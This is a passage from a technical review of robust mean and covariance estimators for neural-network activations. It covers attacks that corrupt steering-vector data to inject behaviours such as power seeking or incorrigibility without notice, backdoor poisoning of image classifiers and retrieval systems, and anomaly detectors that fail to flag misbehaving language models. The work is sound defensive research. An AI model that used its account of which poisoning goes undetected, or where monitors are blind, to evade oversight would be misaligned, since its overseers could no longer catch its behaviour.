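| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Simon and colleagues chose the layer of each model where the two centres differed most, so these are extreme cases. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median worked as well as the geometric median. The researchers preferred the geometric median partly because it doesn't require choosing how much to trim, and they computed it from only 500 tokens.

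These are the same simple estimators that helped little with the mixed senses of "field" or the cat images. In the autoencoder, a few tokens lie extremely far out, so any method that limits the influence of distant samples works. The goal is also different, because the extreme tokens are genuine data and the true mean includes them. The geometric median works better because it is not close to that mean.

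### Other uses of a robust centre

Some recent methods use robust centres inside larger systems. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) tracks how a model's internal states change from layer to layer, and subtracts a coordinate-wise median to remove the movement that all tokens share. This centre depends on the choice of axes, so the paper offers the mean or the geometric median as replacements where that matters.

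*Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) presents a method that chooses a smaller training set whose mean is close to the geometric median of the full noisy set. It reports good results under corruption, but warns that the geometric median can be hard to compute or unstable in high dimensions, and that a biased embedding model can undermine the method.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) applies the geometric median to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents that it looks up. An attacker may have planted some of them. If k′ of the k retrieved items are poisoned and k′ is less than half of k, the paper proves that the geometric median lies within

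kΔ/(k − 2k′)

of the mean of the genuine items, where Δ bounds the distance between any two genuine items. The proof uses the balance of pulls described earlier. If the estimate were farther away than this, the genuine items would pull it back more strongly than the poisoned ones could pull it out.

With one poisoned item in ten, the bound is 1.25Δ. This is useful when the genuine items are close together, as documents that answer the same question may be, but much weaker when activations are widely spread. Two standard Gaussian samples in 4,096 dimensions are about 90 units apart, so the bound would be at least 113 units, which is more than the distance between the mean and almost any single sample.

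## Do robust means protect steering vectors from bad training data?

In the main test of corrupted steering data, the Lee-Valiant robust mean undid most of the damage, while the other estimators did little. Some kinds of corruption mainly shorten the steering vector, which a user can correct by increasing the steering strength, so the estimator is most useful when bad examples change the vector's direction.

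### The experiment

In a March 2026 study, Anderson and colleagues steered instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B towards six behaviours: myopia, coordinating with other AIs, incorrigibility (resisting changes to one's goals), a survival instinct, power seeking and wealth seeking. For each behaviour, they computed the vector from 800 pairs of examples and tested it on another 200. They ran each experiment three times, corrupting a different random set of examples each time.

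Their main measure uses logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for its next token. For each test question, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, then averaged the differences over the questions. A higher average means stronger steering.

The user multiplies a steering vector by a number α, the steering strength, before adding it to an activation. Anderson and colleagues tried strengths from −2 to 2 with the clean vector and chose the largest one at which the score was still rising. They then used the same α for every corrupted vector, so any shortening of the vector weakened the steering.

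They also picked behaviours that steer well with clean data. Their results therefore concern vectors that worked before the corruption.

### How each kind of corruption changes the vector

Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the examples with the behaviour and μ₋ the mean of those without it, so the clean steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋. Suppose someone swaps the labels of a randomly chosen fraction ε of the pairs. The positive set is now a mixture with mean (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋, and the negative set has mean (1 − ε)μ₋ + εμ₊. Their difference is

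(1 − ε)(μ₊ − μ₋) − ε(μ₊ − μ₋) = (1 − 2ε)v.

Swapping 30% of the labels shrinks the vector to 40% of its original length but doesn't change its direction. At 50% the vector is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

This holds exactly only on average, because the swapped pairs in any one dataset differ slightly from the rest. The resulting error in direction is small when there are hundreds of pairs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found cosine similarities above 0.99 between vectors computed from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples. If the data here vary about as much, the vector computed after swapping 30% of 800 pairs should have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more with the clean vector.

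Real labelling errors may not be random. If the mislabelled pairs have an average difference of u instead of v, the corrupted vector is v − 2εu, which has a different direction from v unless u points the same way as v. A rater that consistently misjudges one style of answer could therefore change the vector's direction as well as its length.

For the second kind of corruption, Anderson and colleagues replaced a fraction ε of the examples with random characters, matched in length to the real examples. If this text has the same average activation in the positive and negative sets, it cancels in the difference, and the original vector v shrinks to (1 − ε)v. Random text then shortens the vector half as much as swapping the same number of labels.

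The third kind of corruption replaces a fraction ε of the pairs with examples of another behaviour, whose steering vector is w. The resulting vector is (1 − ε)v + εw, which is rotated from v towards w. The table shows all three cases at 30% corruption, assuming v and w have length 1. It uses the cosine similarities between behaviours that Anderson and colleagues measured on clean data.

| What replaces 30% of the data | Component along v | Angle from v | Component along w, before and after |
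|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.70 | 0° | – |
| The same pairs with labels swapped | 0.40 | 0° | – |
| An opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 0.50 | 24° | −0.67, then −0.17 |
| A nearly unrelated behaviour (cosine −0.12) | 0.66 | 24° | −0.12, then 0.22 |
| A similar behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 0.94 | 11° | 0.80, then 0.86 |

The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random text shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction, and swapped labels shortened it much more. Only the examples of another behaviour systematically changed its direction.

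The opposed pair in the table is coordination with other AIs and incorrigibility. A clean coordination vector suppresses incorrigibility, and the injected examples at first only weaken this suppression. By the formula, the vector would start to promote incorrigibility only when injected examples made up about 40% of the data. An unrelated behaviour is easier to inject because the clean vector barely suppresses it.

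### How much the steering suffered

Steering towards the intended behaviour changed little when up to 10% or 20% of the training data was corrupted. Random text usually had a small effect even at higher levels. Swapped labels and examples of opposed behaviours damaged steering substantially above about 20%, and the injected examples also raised the score for the behaviour they showed.

Some of this tolerance probably comes from the model, since vectors in a range of directions can produce the same behaviour. In a preliminary test, Anderson and colleagues added artificial outliers directly to the activations to rotate the vector by a chosen angle. Performance fell as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between runs, and some moderate rotations improved the average score. Braun and colleagues found that training prompts worded in different ways produced vectors that steered about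 equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. A vector's angle from the clean one is therefore only a rough guide to how well it works.

A user might not notice the corruption. On a 100-question general-knowledge test, models steered with corrupted vectors scored about the same as models steered with clean ones. Anderson and colleagues warn that an added behaviour could go undetected because steering towards the main behaviour still works.

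Most results were similar in all three models. In a minority of cases, examples of another behaviour raised that behaviour's score in Llama but not in Mistral or OLMo. Two other measures mostly agreed with the main score: the share of questions on which the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour, and a language model's ratings of open-ended responses from 0 to 10, which were noisier.

### Which robust means helped

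The Lee-Valiant estimator, which drops or down-weights the samples farthest from a rough first estimate, was the most consistent. Anderson and colleagues applied it to the positive and negative sets separately and subtracted the results. When the corruption was random text, its steering scores were indistinguishable from those of the inlier means up to 30% corruption. When the corruption was swapped labels, it nearly matched the inlier means except at around 40% corruption. It also removed most of the effect of opposed behaviours and made almost no difference on clean data.

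When labels were swapped, the estimator restored much of the steering vector's lost length but barely changed its direction. The restored length was enough to recover most of the steering score because swapping the labels had hardly changed the direction.

The other candidates, chosen because they did well in Anderson and Phillips's tests, were median of means, QUE and coordinate-wise pruning, which discards extreme values in each coordinate. They consistently did worse than Lee-Valiant, and most gave almost the same steering scores as the plain mean. QUE often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because the inliers aren't Gaussian and have more dimensions than samples.

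To check the effect of sample size, they repeated some experiments with an expanded dataset of 8,068 training examples. The results varied less between runs, but corruption still did meaningful damage and Lee-Valiant still undid only part of it. Too little data therefore can't fully explain why robust means fall short, though it may still contribute. At 30% corruption and d = 4,096, the guarantee for Gaussian data requires on the order of 45,000 samples, more than five times as many as the expanded dataset has.

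They also tried subtracting the activations within each pair first and then taking a robust mean of the differences, instead of estimating two robust means and subtracting them. The order affects the result for robust means, though not for plain means. Taking the differences first usually removed less of the outliers' effect, even though it cancels whatever the two examples in a pair share, such as the topic of the question.

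One possible reason is that the injected examples share a topic, which helps to identify them. Questions about power seeking may produce activations far from those of questions about myopia, whichever answer follows. An estimator applied to each set separately can use this distance to exclude the injected examples, but subtracting the activations within each pair cancels it.

### When the injected behaviour resembles the intended one

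The Lee-Valiant estimator was less reliable when the two behaviours had similar steering vectors. For example, the wealth-seeking and power-seeking vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.77. When power-seeking examples corrupted the wealth-seeking data, the robust vector ended up closer to the power-seeking vector than the non-robust vector from the same data did. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the estimator wrongly down-weighted the wealth-seeking examples as outliers.

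The formula for mixed behaviours can be used to estimate how much error a robust estimator could add by discarding good examples. At 30% corruption, the plain vector turns about 12 degrees. If the estimator then discarded 30% of the data, all of it typical inliers, the injected share would rise to 43% and the angle to about 17 degrees. The extra error is modest because the vectors for the two behaviours already point in similar directions.

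An attacker would gain little by adding power-seeking examples to wealth-seeking data, because a clean wealth-seeking vector already promotes power seeking. When the injected behaviour was similar to the intended one, corruption had smaller and less consistent effects, and in several cases it improved steering towards the intended behaviour. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a mixture of related examples may generalise better. Lee-Valiant sometimes made steering worse in these cases, but it usually still reduced the effect on the injected behaviour.

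### Would tuning the length be enough?

A model receives only the product αv, so doubling the strength α exactly compensates for halving the vector v. If 30% of the labels are swapped, multiplying α by 2.5 restores the expected vector without robust statistics. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a method that tunes the vector's length could be almost immune to this kind of corruption, and they make a similar point about random text.

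Their experiments therefore exaggerate the harm for anyone who tunes α on the vector they actually use. Researchers often need to do this because methods produce vectors of different lengths. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but another method finds a much shorter vector in a similar direction.

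Tuning the steering strength can work even if the test questions contain the same labelling errors. A question with swapped answers contributes its score with the sign reversed, so randomly swapping a fraction ε of the answers multiplies the expected score by 1 − 2ε at every strength, and the best strength stays the same. But at 30% swapped labels, the differences between strengths shrink to 40% of their true size, so measuring them with the same relative precision takes about six times as many questions.

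An accurate length still has some value when the steering strength α is fixed, because a short vector then steers too weakly. Braun and colleagues ran most of their experiments at α = 1. There may also be no single strength that suits every prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a simplified language model steered with a difference of means in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and the α at which it peaks depends on the prompt. They found the same pattern in modern language models.

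Some methods therefore adjust the steering strength for each input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trains a classifier to do this and tests it by adding noise to the training activations. With enough noise, the classifier's output settled around 0.5, which roughly halved the steering strength everywhere but did no other harm. A larger multiplier would correct this, as with random text.

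A larger multiplier can't correct the steering vector's direction. When 30% of the data comes from an opposed behaviour, the component along v falls to 0.50. Doubling the multiplier restores it, but also doubles the component perpendicular to v, from 0.22 to 0.45. With the nearly unrelated behaviour, a multiplier large enough to restore the full effect on the intended behaviour also strengthens the behaviour the attacker injected, raising the component along it from 0.22 to 0.33.

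Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a wrong direction can worsen steering. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from a benchmark, taking about 90% of the training examples from one of five topics. The resulting steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction. They scored steering on how strongly the concept appears, fluency, and how well the model follows instructions. Vectors from data with a natural mix of topics scored 0.565, while those from the skewed data scored 0.306, a drop of 46%. Every vector was rescaled to length 1 before the steering strength was applied, so the drop came from the direction.

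The main reason to use Lee-Valiant is therefore to protect against injected behaviours that are opposed or unrelated to the intended one. For random text and randomly swapped labels, tuning the steering strength is simpler and should work about as well.

### Flaws shared by most of the examples

The topic experiment also shows a limit of robust means. The examples from the dominant topic were genuine and formed the majority, so an estimator that looked for outliers would be more likely to discard the other 10%, which would make the bias worse.

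Similar flaws occur in widely used data. One version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, offers a choice between two answers to each question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues built a classifier that uses only features such as negation, hedging and length, without the question. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, it ranks the correct one higher 71.5% of the time, according to *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*. Their cleaned version keeps 476 of the 790 pairs. A truthfulness vector computed from the full set could partly encode hedging or length, and there is no reason to expect a robust mean to remove them.

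Xenos and colleagues deal with shared flaws by comparing concepts. They measure how far each concept's activations spread from a common centre, then look for directions in which the target concept spreads more than the other concepts do on average. They keep only the part of the steering vector that lies in those directions (32 by default). This mostly removes a topic that varies within every concept. On the skewed data, the method raised the score to 0.543 without topic labels, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction.

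This method needs data for several other concepts. It could also fail against an injected behaviour that none of those concepts contains, because the injected examples would add spread only to the target concept. Xenos and colleagues injected a topic rather than a second behaviour, so their results don't show whether the method would fail in this way.

### Cleaning with sparse autoencoders

Several groups clean steering vectors with sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers can often interpret. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for Llama-3-8B from only 50 pairs. They used a language model to classify each feature in the vector, based on its description, as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour being steered. They then subtracted the irrelevant features and added relevant ones that the small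 dataset had missed.

They classed more than 93% of the features in the original vectors as noise. The refined vectors beat the plain mean difference on all five behaviours, by 8 to 14 percentage points. Success at inducing sycophancy, for example, rose from 20% to 34%. With 50 test questions per behaviour, a gain of 8 points is four questions, but chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since every behaviour improved.

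In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) select autoencoder features by statistics instead of meaning. They amplify the features whose averages differ most between the positive and negative sets, relative to their variance, then compute the steering vector from the modified activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this improved steering with the mean difference by 2 to 16 percentage points on six concepts. They tried up to 35 combinations of settings per concept, so the smallest gains may partly come from picking the best combination.

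Both methods target irrelevant features in ordinary data. Neither study replaced good examples with bad ones, so their gains can't be compared directly with Lee-Valiant's. Judging features by meaning might work better against an injected behaviour than selecting them by statistics. For example, if someone injected power-seeking examples into the data for a myopia vector, power-seeking features would differ between the two sets, and a statistical rule could amplify them. A judge that read the features' descriptions could reject them as irrelevant to myopia, though it might keep them in a wealth-seeking vector.

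*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small autoencoder on steering vectors and rebuilds each one from a few basis vectors with nonnegative weights. This method might reveal swapped labels if it were applied to the differences between individual pairs. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its difference, and because the weights can't be negative, the autoencoder would need separate basis vectors to represent the reversed difference.

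### Filtering by size

Simpler filters can make corruption worse. *SafeSteer* (2025) computes the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless text in each pair, then drops the shorter half of these differences because a short one may mean the model hardly distinguishes the two texts. Swapping a pair's labels doesn't change the length of its difference, so this filter can't detect swaps. If a tenth of the pairs were faulty and all had unusually long differences, the filter would double their share to 20%. Lee-Valiant instead reduces the influence of outlying differences.

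*Steering Awareness* (2025) includes the geometric median among its methods for building steering vectors. The median probably offers little protection against examples with swapped labels or examples of another behaviour, because their activations may be about as far from the centre as those of good examples.

The length of a steering vector isn't a reliable sign of corruption either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the number of examples grew, even though steering improved. Sampling noise would have this effect, because it adds more length to a vector computed from fewer examples. A short vector may therefore come from bad labels or from more data.

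### Vectors that fail on clean data

Steering can fail even when the training data are uncorrupted. Braun and colleagues tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B with uncorrupted data. On average, steering had the intended effect, but it made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test samples. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Steering worked best when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. When the differences were scattered, their average described few of the pairs well. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction can't represent adequately. A robust mean would still be a single direction, so it wouldn't solve this problem.

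Researchers could also use the agreement between pairs to check the data for swapped labels. If the correctly labelled pairs agree closely, a pair with swapped labels has a negative cosine similarity with the steering vector, so researchers could read through the pairs with negative similarity. For behaviours that steer poorly, many correctly labelled pairs would have negative similarity too.

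## Can robust covariance methods find poisoned or anomalous inputs?

Robust covariance methods have found nearly all the poisoned images in several training sets, but only after researchers reduced the activations from thousands of dimensions to a hundred or fewer. On language models, detection with related methods ranges from perfect to no better than chance, depending on the model and the task.

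A robust mean estimator can ignore outliers that cancel out or lie too close to the inliers to shift the average much. A detector of poisoned or anomalous inputs has to find those too, because a few of them may be enough to change what a model learns. False positives matter less when cleaning a training set, which can usually lose a few hundred good samples, than in a deployed system, where each one is a false alarm.

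### Spectral signatures

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as one pixel of a certain colour, and labels them as the same target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns images with the trigger to the target class. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied such attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. As few as 250 poisoned images could make a network misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger.

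Their defence applies the idea behind eigenvalue filtering to the network's activations. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations in one of its last layers. Within each class, the defender subtracts the mean, finds the direction of largest variance, and scores each image by its squared deviation along that direction. The defender then removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and trains a new network on the rest. Unlike the filter, this method takes only one round and doesn't whiten the data.

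The poisoned images don't stand out enough in the raw pixels to be detected there. Training should amplify the trigger in the network's activations, because the trigger alone predicts the label. The largest singular value of the centred activations measures their spread in the most variable direction. It rose from 1,017 to 1,884 when Tran and colleagues added poisoned pictures of cars to the cat class. Their method often removed every poisoned image.

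The method provably works if the squared distance between the centres of the clean and poisoned activations is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. For the guarantee to hold, the centres must be about 11σ apart with 250 poisoned images among 5,250, and about 16σ apart with 125 among 5,125. Because σ must cover the most variable direction, the guarantee requires a very large separation when the variance differs across directions.

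### Poison in a low-variance direction

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this defence fails when there are fewer poisoned images or several different triggers. They traced the failures to the defence looking only at the direction of largest variance, while the poisoned images often differed from the clean ones in directions where the clean images varied little.

Suppose the clean activations have variance 400 in one direction and 1 in another, and the mean of 125 poisoned images lies 20 units from the mean of 5,000 clean ones in the second direction. The poisoned images raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 10.5, which is still far below 400, so the top eigenvector points in the first direction, where the poisoned images look ordinary. They would have to be about 130 units away for the top eigenvector to point in the second direction.

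If the defender knew the clean covariance, whitening would solve this problem. The clean data would then have a variance of 1 in both directions, and the second direction would stand out with an overall variance of 10.5.

Whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the images instead scales away the variance that the outliers added, as in the earlier example of covariance shrinkage, so no direction stands out for QUE. The poisoned images may still be far from the mean overall, but after ordinary whitening, the centre of a group that makes up a fraction ε of the data is at most √((1 − ε)/ε) units from the mean, however far away it was before. For 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the limit is 3.2 units. A typical sample in 60 dimensions is about 7.7 units from the mean, so the group could easily go unnoticed.

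SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean covariance robustly. It has four steps:

1. Project the activations of the target class onto their k directions of largest variance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean activations with the robust Gaussian method of Diakonikolas and colleagues.
3. Whiten all the activations with that estimate.
4. Compute QUE scores with α = 4 and remove the highest-scoring images, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones.

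Hayase and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer network whose activations had 4,096 dimensions. Most of their attacks labelled pictures of trucks as deer. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contained one of three trigger pixels, and the test images contained all three. The periodic attack added a faint repeating pattern. The table gives the number of poisoned images that each defence found, and the share of triggered test images on which the backdoor worked after retraining.

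| Attack | Poisoned images | Backdoor success, no defence | Spectral signatures: found, then success | SPECTRE: found, then success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471, 0.4% | 500, 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103, 88% | 249, 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0, 83% | 122, 0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147, 97% | 486, 0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 0, 35% | 122, 0% |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96% | 2, 97% | 249, 0.1% |

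When 125 images were poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the older defence seems to have strengthened the backdoor. It removed about 190 images, all of them clean, which raised the share of poisoned images among the rest. The size of this effect is uncertain because Hayase and colleagues trained only one network for each result.

SPECTRE also discards clean images. It removes 750 images to catch 500 poisoned ones, so at least 250 of those removed are clean. Losing them did little harm, since the retrained networks still classified 92.5% to 93.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

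In other tests of SPECTRE, the robust estimate was usually necessary. Of 125 images poisoned with a single pixel, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. Of 125 images poisoned with two periodic patterns, it found 124 with robust whitening and none otherwise. Robust whitening made no difference in a few cases, including a 500-image attack that SPECTRE could defeat without whitening.

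Ordinary whitening worked better on large groups of poisoned images than on small ones, finding 94% of 500 one-pixel images but only 41% of 125. The distance limit for a single tight group suggests that large groups should be harder to find, but these large groups probably weren't tight. Hayase and colleagues observed that the 500 images varied widely in many directions, which puts individual images far from the mean even if the group's centre is close to it.

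The same observation explains why QUE beat simpler scores. When the 500 one-pixel images varied in many directions, scoring by the top eigenvector alone missed 118 of them, while QUE missed none. A group of 62 images with three different pixels stood out in only one direction. Scoring by distance from the mean weighted the uninformative directions as heavily as that one and missed 22 of the images, while QUE missed five.

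### How many dimensions to keep

The guarantee for the robust covariance estimate requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, and each class has 5,000. Ignoring constants, that is enough for about seven dimensions at ε = 0.1. SPECTRE often keeps many more dimensions, so the guarantee doesn't explain its success. Projection does increase the number of samples per dimension, from 1.2 in the full space to 50 at k = 100. With 50 samples per dimension, sampling noise raises the largest covariance eigenvalue of clean Gaussian data only from 1 to about 1.3.

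Hayase and colleagues found that no single k worked for every attack. Projecting onto too few dimensions can remove the direction that separates the poisoned images, while projecting onto too many includes directions in which the clean activations are heavy-tailed, which makes the covariance estimate unreliable. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE needed k to be at most 55, and they warn that k = 60 can fail completely. In another attack, with 31 poisoned images, k had to be at least 85.

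Low-variance directions probably cause trouble because whitening magnifies them. A clean image with an extreme value in such a direction contributes little to the total variance before whitening, but may be many units from the mean afterward. A robust estimator can make this worse if it treats extreme clean values as outliers, because it then underestimates the variance and whitening stretches that direction too much.

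To choose k, the defender runs SPECTRE for each candidate value, recomputes the covariance from the remaining images, and uses it to whiten the whole class, including the removed images. The defender then picks the k with the highest average QUE score. If SPECTRE has removed the poisoned images, they no longer affect the covariance, so they stand out strongly after whitening.

| Choice of k | Average share of poisoned images found | Lowest share in any attack |
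|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Chosen by average QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same average can identify the target class, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Hayase and colleagues computed it for all ten classes and picked the class with the highest value. This method identified the target class in every attack that worked on more than a third of triggered test images.

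The defender still has to estimate how many images are poisoned and, as with QUE's stopping rule, should err on the high side.

SPECTRE was also less reliable for some other pairs of classes. When 125 pictures of deer with three different pixels carried the label "automobile", it found none. When 500 pictures of airplanes carried the label "truck", it found 374, and the backdoor still worked on 58% of triggered images after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer. Some kinds of poisoning may not separate poisoned inputs from clean ones in activation space. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) found that this separation varied widely across ten attacks on image classifiers.

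### QUE on language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) adapted QUE to find inputs on which a language model behaves abnormally. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detector had to pick out the prompts with names from the second group.

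The detector had a trusted dataset of easy questions with Alice-like names. The test questions were harder and used different names. Because the trusted data contained no anomalies, this version of QUE whitened the test data with an ordinary covariance instead of a robust estimate. It then looked for directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data. Its results are therefore evidence about QUE as a score, but not about robust covariance estimation.

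They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

QUE's mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
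|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition (each) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the last three tasks, so there was no abnormal behaviour to detect. Without those tasks, the average for Llama is about 0.90. Llama did learn the difference on the population task, but QUE was barely better than guessing there. The population and science tasks were also unfair to the detector because nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test data, which made even normal test questions look unusual.

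A high score doesn't prove that the detector found the faulty reasoning. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet QUE separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. On questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer, QUE's average AUROC on Mistral was still 0.926. QUE may have responded to the names or to some other effect they had on the activations. Johnston and colleagues had introduced the extra names because they suspected this. With the extra names, detection with a simpler Gaussian score became harder or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

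### Other scores in the same study

The simpler Gaussian score was the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean after whitening. Johnston and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance from the trusted data and scored each test input separately. The score's mean AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

This comparison favours QUE, because QUE used the whole unlabelled test set to find directions of excess variance. A monitor that has to judge each input as it arrives can't do that at first. Anomalies were also common in the test set, which made these directions easier to find than they would be if anomalies were rare.

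Two other Gaussian methods also used the test set. The first, a likelihood ratio, compared each input's likelihood under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with its likelihood under a Gaussian fitted to the test data, and reached 0.828 on Mistral. The second repeatedly refitted the two Gaussians as it reassigned the test inputs between them, and reached 0.778. QUE's lead over the likelihood ratio is smaller when layers are scored separately. Averaged over layers and tasks, QUE's single-layer AUROC on Mistral was about 0.81, and the likelihood ratio's was about 0.75.

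The local outlier factor doesn't assume a Gaussian, but compares how crowded an input's neighbourhood is with how crowded its neighbours' are. It did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance (0.846 versus 0.762). But the two methods succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97, so the Gaussian assumption can't explain most of the failures.

The distance between the two groups explains more of them. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the centres of the Alice and Bob activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, reported in an undated post that the Alice and Bob activations were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. It called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority, because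 Llama could clearly behave abnormally without any of the methods reliably detecting it.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would then catch about 43% of anomalies at a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 would catch about 12%. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, about 96% of the inputs the better detector flags at that threshold would be normal.

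### The minimum covariance determinant

A Mahalanobis detector needs a mean and covariance estimated from normal data. If that data contains errors, an older robust method, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), can be used to estimate them. It looks for the subset of a given size, often just over half the samples, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume the samples occupy, so the chosen subset is compact and tends to leave out distant outliers.

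Finding the best subset exactly is intractable. The usual approximation starts with a random subset, computes its mean and covariance, keeps the samples with the smallest Mahalanobis distances, and repeats.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, used MCD to fit a Gaussian to each class's activations in networks trained with wrong labels. They then assigned each test image to the most likely class, so they measured classification accuracy, not how many wrong labels they could flag. The table gives their results for one network on CIFAR-10.

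| Random wrong labels | Network's own output | Gaussians, ordinary covariance | Gaussians, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 80.3% |
| 60% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 67.7% |

MCD performed no worse than the ordinary covariance on clean data, and its advantage grew with the number of wrong labels. The paper's theorem assumes equal variance in every direction, unlimited samples, and outliers that are more spread out than the clean data. The last assumption fits random wrong labels, which mix images from many classes, better than it fits a backdoor, where the poisoned images may form a compact group.

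MCD also needs more samples than dimensions. With fewer, such as 800 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix of every subset has a determinant of zero, so the determinant can't be used to choose between subsets.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, dealt with this by reducing the dimensions first, as SPECTRE does. They wanted to detect texts in which an attacker had replaced a few words to make a classifier fail. The 768-dimensional activations of BERT and RoBERTa had variances as small as about 10⁻¹² in some directions, so whitening would have greatly magnified numerical errors. They projected the activations with kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that can capture curved patterns, then fitted a Gaussian to each class with MCD. They flagged texts with low likelihood under these Gaussians as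 suspicious.

The method had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The competing methods included a Gaussian fitted without MCD or dimension reduction, a score based on rare words, and the likelihood of the text under GPT-2. MCD doesn't fully explain the result, because reducing the dimensions also made the covariance much more stable.

### Normalising activations

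More samples don't always make a Gaussian detector work. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied image classifiers with over a million training images and about a thousand dimensions. They fitted a mean to each class and one shared covariance to all classes, and scored a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. The method worked very well on some networks and badly on others with similar accuracy.

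They found that in the networks where it failed, the activations violated the Gaussian assumption because they had heavy tails and some classes varied much more than others. Both problems came with large differences in the length of the activation vectors, even within a class. In high dimensions, Gaussian activations from one class should all have nearly the same length, as in the thin shell described earlier.

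Differences in activation length also distorted the scores. Images with short activations got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not, so the detector missed the unfamiliar ones. Plain images, such as a solid black square, often produced short activations and went undetected.

Müller and Hein's remedy was to rescale every activation to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance. This brought the activations closer to a Gaussian and made the classes' variances more similar. With the detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, rescaling cut the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 networks. For SwinV2-B, the share fell from 41.6% to 26.7%.

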